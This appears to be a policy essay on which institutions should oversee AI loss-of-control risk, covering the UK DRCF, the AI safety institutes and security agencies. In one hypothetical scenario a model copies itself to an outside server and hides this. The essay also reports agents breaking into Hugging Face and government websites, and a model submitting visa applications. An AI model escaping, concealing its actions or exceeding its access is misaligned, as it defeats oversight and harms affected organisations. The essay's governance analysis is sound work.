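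All four tools work best when the agencies want to cooperate. Freeman and Rossi conclude that when they don't, somebody must have the power to settle the dispute. They also acknowledge that sharing a task can weaken accountability, since each agency can blame the others for a failure, but they think binding coordination reduces this danger by giving agencies a reason and a chance to watch each other. Shah (2018) is more worried, arguing in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring coordination may make it less clear who is accountable within the executive branch and weaken the president's control over agencies.

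### The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has one of the clearest examples of this model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began in July 2020 as what the FCA calls a voluntary forum. It has four members:

- the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law;
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which joined as a full member in April 2021;
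- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator;
- Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.

The Forum has a chief executive, Kate Jones, but no legal powers of its own, so it cannot fine a company or give orders to a member. It exists for the same reason that people give for having an AI regulator, which is that digital technologies, in the words of an earlier DRCF workplan, "transcend traditional boundaries and remits".

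In December 2021 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed strengthening the Forum by giving it a basis in law, renaming it the Digital Regulation Board and letting it resolve conflicts by directing its members. That would have provided the arbiter that Freeman and Rossi think agencies need when they disagree, but five years later the Forum is still voluntary.

The Forum's AI and Digital Hub was a year-long pilot advice service that opened in April 2024. A company with a new product could send in one question and get one informal answer from several regulators. The government backed the pilot with more than £2 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Multi-agency pilot aims to help innovators navigate regulatory landscape*. Directors from the four regulators sat on the Hub's board, and a joint team did the work.

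The Forum published its evaluation in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (DRCF, October 2025). The lawyer Tom Whittaker summarises the results in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*. The Hub received 30 applications, answered 9 organisations in full and helped 11 in part. It also published eight anonymised case studies, on subjects such as data protection for businesses that help smaller firms adopt AI. Companies said they understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money, and regulators said they had learned to work together.

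That evidence is encouraging but thin. It relies on what participants said about a free service they had chosen to use. If the Hub spent the whole grant, it cost more than £100,000 for each organisation it helped, though some of that presumably paid for setting up a service others could use later. The evaluation also provides more evidence about companies' costs than about public safety. To find out whether joint advice prevents harm, a regulator would have to follow the products after launch.

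The Hub's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, opened in October 2025 with AI agents as its first theme. The DRCF (2026) says the new hub helps regulators understand new risks and talk to developers of complex technologies earlier. The DRCF also published a paper on the future of agents in spring 2026, which warns of both new risks and worse versions of old ones, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* (2026). The DRCF paper defines agentic AI as an agent that acts on behalf of users. This definition suits regulators of products and services, but it poorly describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were taking a test and had no users.

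The DRCF (2026) published its latest annual workplan, the sixth, on 27 April. It plans to study consumers' attitudes to AI risks, review the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and coordinate its members' research through a new Research Lab. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) lists smart data, economic growth and online harms among the DRCF's other priorities. By 30 June the DRCF had asked the public for evidence on consumers' attitudes to AI risks, according to A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF call for input on consumer interest and AI* (2026). One question was how much risk from generative and agentic AI people would accept in return for its benefits. In July the DRCF published lessons from its members' own use of generative AI, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026).

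The government abolished its technology ministry in July 2026. *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* (Howse, 2026) reports that AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while regulation stayed with sector regulators. The Forum rests on an agreement among regulators, so it could continue without the ministry. But it still has no formal authority over AI policy, and the Cabinet Office now has a stronger claim to set priorities across government.

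### A biased lending chatbot

Suppose a British consumer lender uses a chatbot to take loan applications, and the chatbot steers people from some ethnic groups towards more expensive loans. The Forum is useful in cases like this.

The FCA would probably lead. It authorises consumer lenders and requires them to aim for good outcomes for customers. It can order a firm to change its practices, compensate people or pay a fine. The ICO could investigate whether the lender used personal data fairly and gave people the legally required protections for important automated decisions. The CMA could act if the chatbot misled consumers, though it might well leave a case about a lender to the FCA. Ofcom would have little to do, because its online safety powers mainly cover search services and services on which users share content.

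The Forum could help both before the launch and after a complaint. Before the launch, the lender could have asked the Hub for advice, since the question fell to at least two members. The regulators might have told it to compare offers across ethnic groups. After a complaint, the FCA and ICO could share what they know, as far as the law allows. The FCA could see which customers got worse offers, and the ICO could find out which data led the chatbot to make them.

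Third, the regulators' demands could conflict. To test for ethnic bias, the lender needs to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. If the FCA asked for results by ethnic group and the ICO told the lender to collect as little data as possible, the lender could not easily satisfy both. UK law allows some use of sensitive data to monitor equality, so the regulators could agree on a safe method and publish it, which would also help every other lender.

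The regulators could also agree on who brings the case. In 1954, the US Food and Drug Administration and Federal Trade Commission agreed that only one of them would normally take action against a company over prescription drug advertising. But if the FCA and ICO could not agree, the Forum could not choose between them, though the board proposed by the Lords committee could have.

A more surprising weakness is that the Forum doesn't include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces Britain's main law against discrimination. The other regulators can still consult the Commission, but somebody has to remember to do so. A coordinating body can only join up its own members, and the Forum is missing a regulator it needs even for discrimination, a fairly ordinary AI harm.

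### A dangerous model before release

Suppose a developer in London is testing an unreleased model. The model tries to copy itself to an outside server and hides what it has done. Staff notice and stop it, and the company tells nobody.

The FCA has no role because the company isn't a financial firm. Ofcom has no online service to regulate, and no consumer has bought anything that would concern the CMA. The ICO is the most likely to have jurisdiction. Data protection law applies if the developer trained the model on personal data, and if an escaping agent stole personal data from another company, that company might have to report the breach. But the ICO would investigate the use and security of personal data, and would have no general power to decide whether the model was too dangerous to keep running.

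A worried developer could not have relied on the Hub either, because it took only questions that involved at least two of the Forum's members, and this one involves one at most. The AI Security Institute has the right expertise, but it is not a member of the Forum and can test a model only if the developer agrees.

None of Freeman and Rossi's tools would solve the problem by itself. A duty to consult is useless if no agency has a decision to make. The four regulators could sign an agreement that made the ICO responsible for unreleased models, but Parliament would not have given the ICO any power over those models. The regulators could not write joint rules on containment unless each had authority over part of the subject. An instruction from the prime minister could make departments pay attention, but it would not create a legal duty for the company.

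Informal pressure may achieve more than the government has legal power to require, as it did with the launch of GPT-5.6 in the United States. But a government can only press a company about a model if it knows the model exists, and in this example the company has not told it. Creating a duty to report would require legislation.

The case also shows why the four regulators may not notice the gap. Each learns about AI from the companies and customers in its own field, and an unreleased model has not reached any of them. In August 2026 Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates similarly warned that regulators in general could overlook risks that span several sectors. Howse reports that Gates wants countries to create national bodies that can set AI priorities across government.

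### Can a council create new powers?

The two cases support the claim that coordination can join powers but cannot create them. The distinction is a little less sharp in practice, because joining powers can let agencies do things that neither could do alone. For instance, the US energy regulator signed an agreement in 2005 that lets it request trading data from the derivatives regulator. It gained no new legal authority, but it could do its existing job with information it would otherwise have lacked. Similarly, under the car standards, EPA could give manufacturers credit for better air conditioning much more freely than the highway agency could, so the joint programme was more flexible than the highway agency's own would have been.

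In both examples, an agency already had authority over the companies concerned. Britain has no such agency for unreleased models, and the combined powers of four regulators still leave most of the danger uncovered.

A legislature can give a council real powers. After the financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. It can help settle disputes between them, and it must look for gaps in regulation and report to Congress every year. It can also vote to place a large financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The council can therefore assign responsibility for a risk that no regulator covered, without a new law each time. This is probably the best model for people who want a council to deal with AI risks that no agency owns. It works because Congress decided in advance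 which powers the Federal Reserve would have over the companies the council chose. An AI council would need a regulator with similar powers to take on the risks it assigned, so lawmakers would still have to do much of the work of designing that regulator.

Defenders of a weaker council also reply that even if it cannot fill a gap, it can find one and tell lawmakers. Its members know where their own authority ends, so by comparing notes they can find the risks that none of them covers. The Forum's planned review of measures for managing AI risks could do some of this. If it asked each of the four members what they could do about the London developer, their short answers would show the gap.

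So far the British evidence for this reply is weak. The House of Commons committee that listed ten gaps in the UK's rules for frontier AI found them without needing a council of regulators. The Forum's review is part of a project about consumers, so it may well miss dangers that arise before an AI system reaches consumers. A regulator also has little reason to use scarce staff time on a risk it has no duty to control.

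Lawmakers could make the Forum better at this without turning it into a regulator. They could add the AI Security Institute and the equality commission as members, require a yearly public list of risks that no member can control, and give ministers a deadline to respond to it. Freeman and Rossi describe a comparable rule in US chemicals law. A committee drawn from several agencies recommends substances for EPA's attention, and EPA must act or publish its reasons for not acting. A minister could still refuse to fill a gap, but would have to do so publicly and under their own name.

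## The case for giving AI safety institutes a wider mandate

AISI can examine the London developer's model only if the developer agrees, and its American counterpart, CAISI, also depends on companies' consent. Some people would give these institutes the powers they lack and make them responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, instead of creating a new regulator.

### How the institutes work

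AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister at the time, recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI surprised even the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAISI goes back to an order that President Biden issued the same year, and it has kept testing models under President Trump.

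Both institutes follow roughly the same steps:

1. A company agrees to cooperate. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. AISI's access is voluntary too, and it has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind.
2. The company gives the testers a model before release. In the Lords proceedings of 16 June 2026, a minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get early access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models.
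3. The testers measure what the model can do and how people could misuse it. In April, for example, AISI showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. It also researches loss of control, and its testers have caught AI agents doing things that nobody had asked them to do.
4. The testers tell the company what they found, so that it can fix problems before the launch.
5. They report to the government and publish some of the results.

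Outsiders can't easily count AISI's tests. The institute had examined more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but in a parliamentary answer in January 2026 the government declined to give "a running commentary" on which ones.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | A government department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Statute of its own | No | No |
| Yearly funding | About $88 million | About $15 million in 2026 |
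| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to order a fix or stop a release | None | None |

The staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The gap may widen, because the British government promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

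The AI Security Institute's legal position is weaker than its budget suggests. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the abolished science and technology ministry. Ministers could move, shrink or close a team like this without asking Parliament.

### What happens when a company refuses

In early September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar US bodies got access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

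A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

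AISI could not insist, so British ministers lobbied. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had dropped the request by 12 October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

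AISI can still do some testing when a company refuses. It needs nobody's permission to study open-weight models, and it found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. It could also test a closed model once it is on sale, but by then the company has already taken the risk of releasing it. And some models never go on general sale. For example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations.

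If a company gives the testers access and then ignores what they find, neither institute can order a change. AISI can publish its findings or warn ministers. CAISI has fewer options, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

Other parts of the US government can act. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which had launched three days earlier, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the senators' letter from Sen. Gillibrand's office. The government at first cited only an undisclosed security concern,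 and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards.

CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before. Yet Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government thus had experts and the power to halt a model, but hardly any connection between the two.

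### What the institutes already have

The best reason to build on the institutes is their staff, who would be very hard to replace. CAISI is small, but its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as AISI's interim director. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

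The institutes also usually have the companies' cooperation. A minister quoted by Westminster Brief called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Companies benefit because the testers find faults the companies missed. OpenAI's launch document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any from CAISI, so the case for building on existing work is stronger in Britain than in the United States.

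After AISI tested Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Finally, AISI can get the prime minister's attention. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham about companies' use of AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript. The directors saw evidence that this use of AI is speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could one day build better AI without human involvement. Their main warning, also highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control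 them".

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains why. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more research, which can in turn improve AI further. If this cycle gets fast enough, companies could develop AI with dangerous abilities before anyone has measured those abilities or tested safeguards against them.

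AISI mainly tests models shortly before their release, but a company that uses a model to build the next one may run it internally for months before releasing it. An institute responsible for the risk of losing control of AI would therefore need access to models much earlier.

The government's answer to the letter was quick but mild. Burnham set out four principles: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must be a force for good. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes only a request for companies to be transparent and an offer of AISI's help in evaluating their models. The letter helped put loss of control at the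 top of the prime minister's agenda, but no company had a new legal duty as a result.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence and asked Burnham whether the AI labs would accept these principles. Burnham replied that people at the labs had told him somebody needed to intervene. If they meant it, they should be willing to accept a law.

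### Three possible upgrades

| Upgrade | What the institute could do | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A legal footing and guaranteed access | Demand models and records | A way to make companies fix what it finds |
| Power to set binding standards | Decide what companies must do and prove | A way to halt a model, unless another body enforces the standards |
| Power to stop a release | Block a model that it considers dangerous | Reach over companies abroad |

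**A legal footing** can be weaker or stronger. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million, but would not require any company to cooperate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects CAISI would do much the same work as now, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would put CAISI in charge of private verifiers but let companies ignore the verifiers' recommendations.

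Guaranteed access is more valuable, and it is easier to arrange in the United States, where most of the companies are. Britain would probably have to make testing a condition of selling a model there. Such a rule would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it to British customers and would have lost nothing by refusing to have it tested. Anthropic might also have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The rule would work better on models meant for general sale, and on Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

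Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks this was sensible at the time but was based on hypothetical abilities. Those abilities have since become real, with Mythos uncovering thousands of unknown security vulnerabilities. A right of access would be a modest first step towards keeping the promise.

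**Binding standards** would build on work the institutes already do. Part of AISI's new funding is for technical standards, and CAISI's parent body writes voluntary ones. In September, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to have the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits. Testers know what they can measure, so they are less likely than other officials to demand proof that nobody can provide. But a safety standard also sets how much danger the public has to accept, which is a political choice, so the institute could draft the standards for a minister or legislature to approve.

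**The power to stop a release** would put the decision close to the evidence, which was missing in June. It is also the hardest power to give a research team, because a halt could cost a company billions of dollars and disrupt everyone who uses the model, and whoever orders it has to be ready to defend it in public.

AISI has sometimes been slow to respond to Parliament. In July, Byrne's committee asked to meet it. In September, Byrne complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months. The date AISI then proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. This is a minor failing in a research institute but would be serious in a body that could take products off the market.

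### Would companies still be candid?

The main objection to a wider mandate is that new powers could make companies less open with the institutes, which rely on that openness to be useful. Companies now show AISI unreleased models and weak points in their safeguards, and the worst they can expect from AISI is an embarrassing finding. If a test could lead to a fine or a ban, their lawyers would want to control what the testers saw, and their engineers might answer only the exact questions they were asked.

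A tester with the power to approve models would have to defend its own decisions. If it had approved a model that later caused harm, it would have a reason to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the problem. AISI doesn't approve models for release, so it has little to lose by revising its findings.

It is unclear how candid companies are now, and therefore how much candour could be lost. The coalition complains in its letter that companies have not been fully open about loss of control incidents with unreleased models. OpenAI may have been more candid with government testers in private. But if California's allegation is right, the company acknowledged about three times as many incidents in response to a subpoena as it had made public.

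The September episode is the best reply to the objection. AISI had avoided acting as an enforcer, but it lost access anyway, for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The model was powerful enough that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first. This may well happen again, since the more powerful a model is, the more reason a company or its government has to keep it from outsiders. Voluntary access is therefore least reliable for the models that most need testing. The September episode is only one case, and AISI regained access within about a month, but a month could be too long next time.

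The objection is also much stronger against a power to halt releases, which gives a company a strong reason to hide bad news, than against a right of access, which only takes away its option to refuse. A government could give an institute the right of access and give the power to halt releases to another body.

### The example of air safety

American air safety partly separates investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. The board cannot punish an airline, but it can subpoena evidence. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky to be frank with the board. An investigator can evidently have strong rights of access without enforcement powers.

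The FAA's record also gives some support to the worry that a regulator will be reluctant to revisit its past judgments. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and for three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, in March 2019, it kept calling the plane airworthy while other countries grounded it. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding, so the delay may have reflected caution about evidence rather than reluctance to admit a mistake.

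However, the board mostly works after accidents, while AISI mostly tests before release. In aviation, the regulator is responsible for checking new designs, though manufacturers do much of the work. The example therefore supports separating the people who investigate failures from those who approved the product, but it is weaker support for separating all testers from all enforcers.

How far AISI's mandate should extend depends on what its tests are for. If they remain advisory, AISI could have a legal right of access and investigate accidents, while another body, such as the separate regulator implied by the Commons committee's findings, decided whether to halt a model. If companies had to pass its tests before release, AISI would be in the FAA's position, and another body should investigate when a model it had passed went wrong. The same would apply to CAISI if the SAFE AI Act gave it powers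 over companies.

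## The case for national security agencies owning loss-of-control risk

The best-known failures of control in 2026 have involved AI agents getting into other people's networks. National security agencies track down network intruders every day, whereas AISI and CAISI study what AI models can do and don't exist to track down an agent that has already got in. These agencies include the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and GCHQ, its British counterpart.

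### What the agencies could bring

National security agencies know a great deal about hackers. Nobody publicly named the attacker for five days after Hugging Face announced its break-in, and a foreign intelligence service was a reasonable suspect. The NSA could have compared the intruders' methods with those of the groups it tracks, and perhaps ruled out a foreign state early. A civilian regulator would have to ask for that comparison, and its staff might lack the security clearances to read the results.

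Governments also have their own systems to protect. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

Secure facilities might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's test environment was not properly cut off from the internet. Classified networks run on separate equipment in guarded buildings, which makes them a safer place to test how well a model can hack, although that separation can fail. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

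An escaped AI agent can keep operating at night and on weekends, so the agency responsible for responding needs staff on duty at all hours. The NSA already runs a 24-hour operations centre, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, responds to serious cyberattacks at any hour. A new regulator would have to build this capacity from scratch.

Intelligence chiefs can also get a leader's attention. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the director heads the US intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. A warning from the director would be harder to ignore than CAISI's test results were in June.

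The agencies also have far more money than CAISI. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, about 5,000 times CAISI's funding for 2026.

Most of these advantages help once an agent is loose. They are less useful for deciding how companies should train and contain their models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has put its intelligence director in charge of a task force on AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Five days later, Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI.

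| Leader | Main job | Work in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs it, and runs a group on the accord with the national cyber director |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon | Vice chair; builds a system for companies to report incidents |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Vice chair; consults industries such as energy and finance |

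The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Of the four leaders, only Clayton comes from an intelligence agency. The Force is therefore a coordinating body chaired by an intelligence official rather than an intelligence agency that owns a risk. It is also temporary. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October started a 120-day period for answering hard questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. One of the Force's aims is to prevent excessive regulation, according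 to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The Force's work partly covers loss of control. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Loss of control seems to belong under the third, though that phrase could also refer to who at a company is responsible for a model.

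The Force has already dealt with something close to loss of control. Its first action came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael's reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. But no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem.

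The accord originally had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

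The external auditors are the most promising part of the pledges, since outsiders may notice what a company's own staff have missed. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Görgen objects that company boards will control the audits, and that no government body is responsible for collecting the results or punishing a company that breaks its pledge.

Kupor and other officials answer that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Directors who read about a danger and then mislead investors could face lawsuits. The approach must be familiar to Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. However, securities law protects investors, and an escaped agent could badly harm a hospital without costing the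 developer's shareholders much.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, thinks self-regulation can work but that safety, security and public trust also require collaboration with the government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

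None of the tools announced so far depends on secret intelligence or a spy agency's technical skill, so the Force is weak evidence about whether such an agency could own the risk.

Clayton's office would also be an odd choice to handle an emergency. A 2016 directive from President Obama split the lead in major cyber incidents. The FBI pursued the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helped the victims, and the director's office supplied intelligence through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Under Tulsi Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, the office decided to fold the core functions of that centre and its biosecurity centre into other units. According to an ODNI fact sheet, it also closed its Strategic Futures Group, which it accused of injecting partisan priorities into intelligence work. A government worried about advanced AI would probably want the long-range forecasts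 that group used to publish.

### The NSA's request and the Energy Department proposal

The NSA has much more technical skill. In August 2026 it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

Wide access makes sense, because agents could also escape from a model that a company never intends to sell. But under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA gets early access only if companies agree, and the government has no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), so the NSA is no better placed than CAISI in this respect.

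Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have given the Energy Department a legal right to obtain code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request from developers of advanced AI models. Developers could not have released a model without taking part in the department's testing program, and violations would have brought fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill listed loss of control among the dangers to study and provided for classified testing.

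The Department of Energy is a possible choice because it designs and maintains America's nuclear weapons, and its laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. Anthropic said in 2025 that the department's National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024.

The department also has long experience with accidents. A nuclear laboratory has to prevent a leak whether the cause is a spy or a faulty valve, so its habits suit loss-of-control risk better than those of an agency that mostly watches foreign governments. But the department would still have to learn how to contain AI agents, and it would have to compete with other employers for people who understand frontier models.

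### Who would respond in Britain?

Britain's plans give security agencies part of the work but do not put one in charge. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by AI minister Narayan (2026) on 12 October 2026, compared AI oversight with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

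The comparison supports a body with both experts and powers. The specific plans are more modest, as Muncaster (2026) describes them in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*:

- The digital and culture department (DCMS), the NCSC and AISI will work out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents.
- The security minister, Dan Jarvis, will lead a programme across government to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, including those that use AI.
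- The government will amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. The changes cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews of serious AI incidents.

The reporting duty could matter most, depending on who has to report. When ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, it covered essential services such as energy and health, as well as data centres and some IT suppliers. If only these organisations have to report, the government will hear about an agent that reaches a hospital, but it may not hear about a London developer whose staff stopped a model from copying itself to an outside server. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the duty's success will depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". Baker also wants companies to monitor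 their agents as they run, since reports often arrive months late.

In his annual threat speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic security service MI5, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film plot and that AI might never mean us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He said MI5, GCHQ and AISI were thinking about what this would mean for national security, but he did not assign responsibility for the risk to any of them.

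If an agent escaped from a London laboratory, the NCSC would probably lead the technical response, as it does for other major cyberattacks. AISI could explain how the model behaves, the police could investigate any crime, and MI5 would take an interest if a foreign state seemed to be involved. The company would have to shut down its own agents, but none of these bodies has a clear power to compel it. Narayan said the three bodies would "develop robust ways" to respond, which suggests they had no settled plan in October.

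### Adversaries and accidents

Intelligence agencies mostly look for people who mean harm. *Intelligence Community*, Carmack's chapter in a conservative policy handbook, quotes the US agencies' mission as delivering "foreign intelligence and counterintelligence information" to leaders. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on "hostile foreign cyber actors". Law enforcement has a similar focus. The Justice Department's new AI task force will lead AI prosecutions (Stanciuc, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, 2026). Its job is to ensure that "bad actors at home or abroad" do not manipulate the technology (Bonk, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

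Loss of control can begin without a bad actor, as it did at OpenAI. The early signs are in a company's training records, test results and internal messages, and intercepting foreign communications will not reveal them. An intelligence agency would need the company's permission or a law to see this material, and would then have little advantage over a civilian inspector with the same access.

An agency used to finding enemies may also see enemies where there are none. If an American company's AI agents broke into a power company, a government that mistakenly blamed a foreign state could retaliate against it.

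In the opposite case, which is at least as worrying, the agents get into a Chinese military network and Washington has to persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The NSA would struggle to do this because breaking into foreign networks is part of its job. A civilian body that regularly published accident reports would be easier to believe.

Supporters of putting a security agency in charge can fairly reply that accidents and attacks are hard to separate. A spy could sabotage a model's training so that it later escapes, or steal a model that has already escaped. Once an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, the defenders isolate machines, change passwords and restore backups whether or not anyone intended the break-in. McCallum's speech also shows that a security chief can take a danger seriously even when no enemy is behind it.

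This reply is a strong argument for putting security agencies in charge of emergency response, but a much weaker one for putting them in charge of detection or rules. Even in an emergency, a security agency may need somebody else's authority. AI agents that use a closed model usually depend on the developer's computers, so the quickest way to stop them may be to order the developer to switch the model off. Neither the NSA nor GCHQ has a general power to give that order.

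### Domestic limits, secrecy and self-interest

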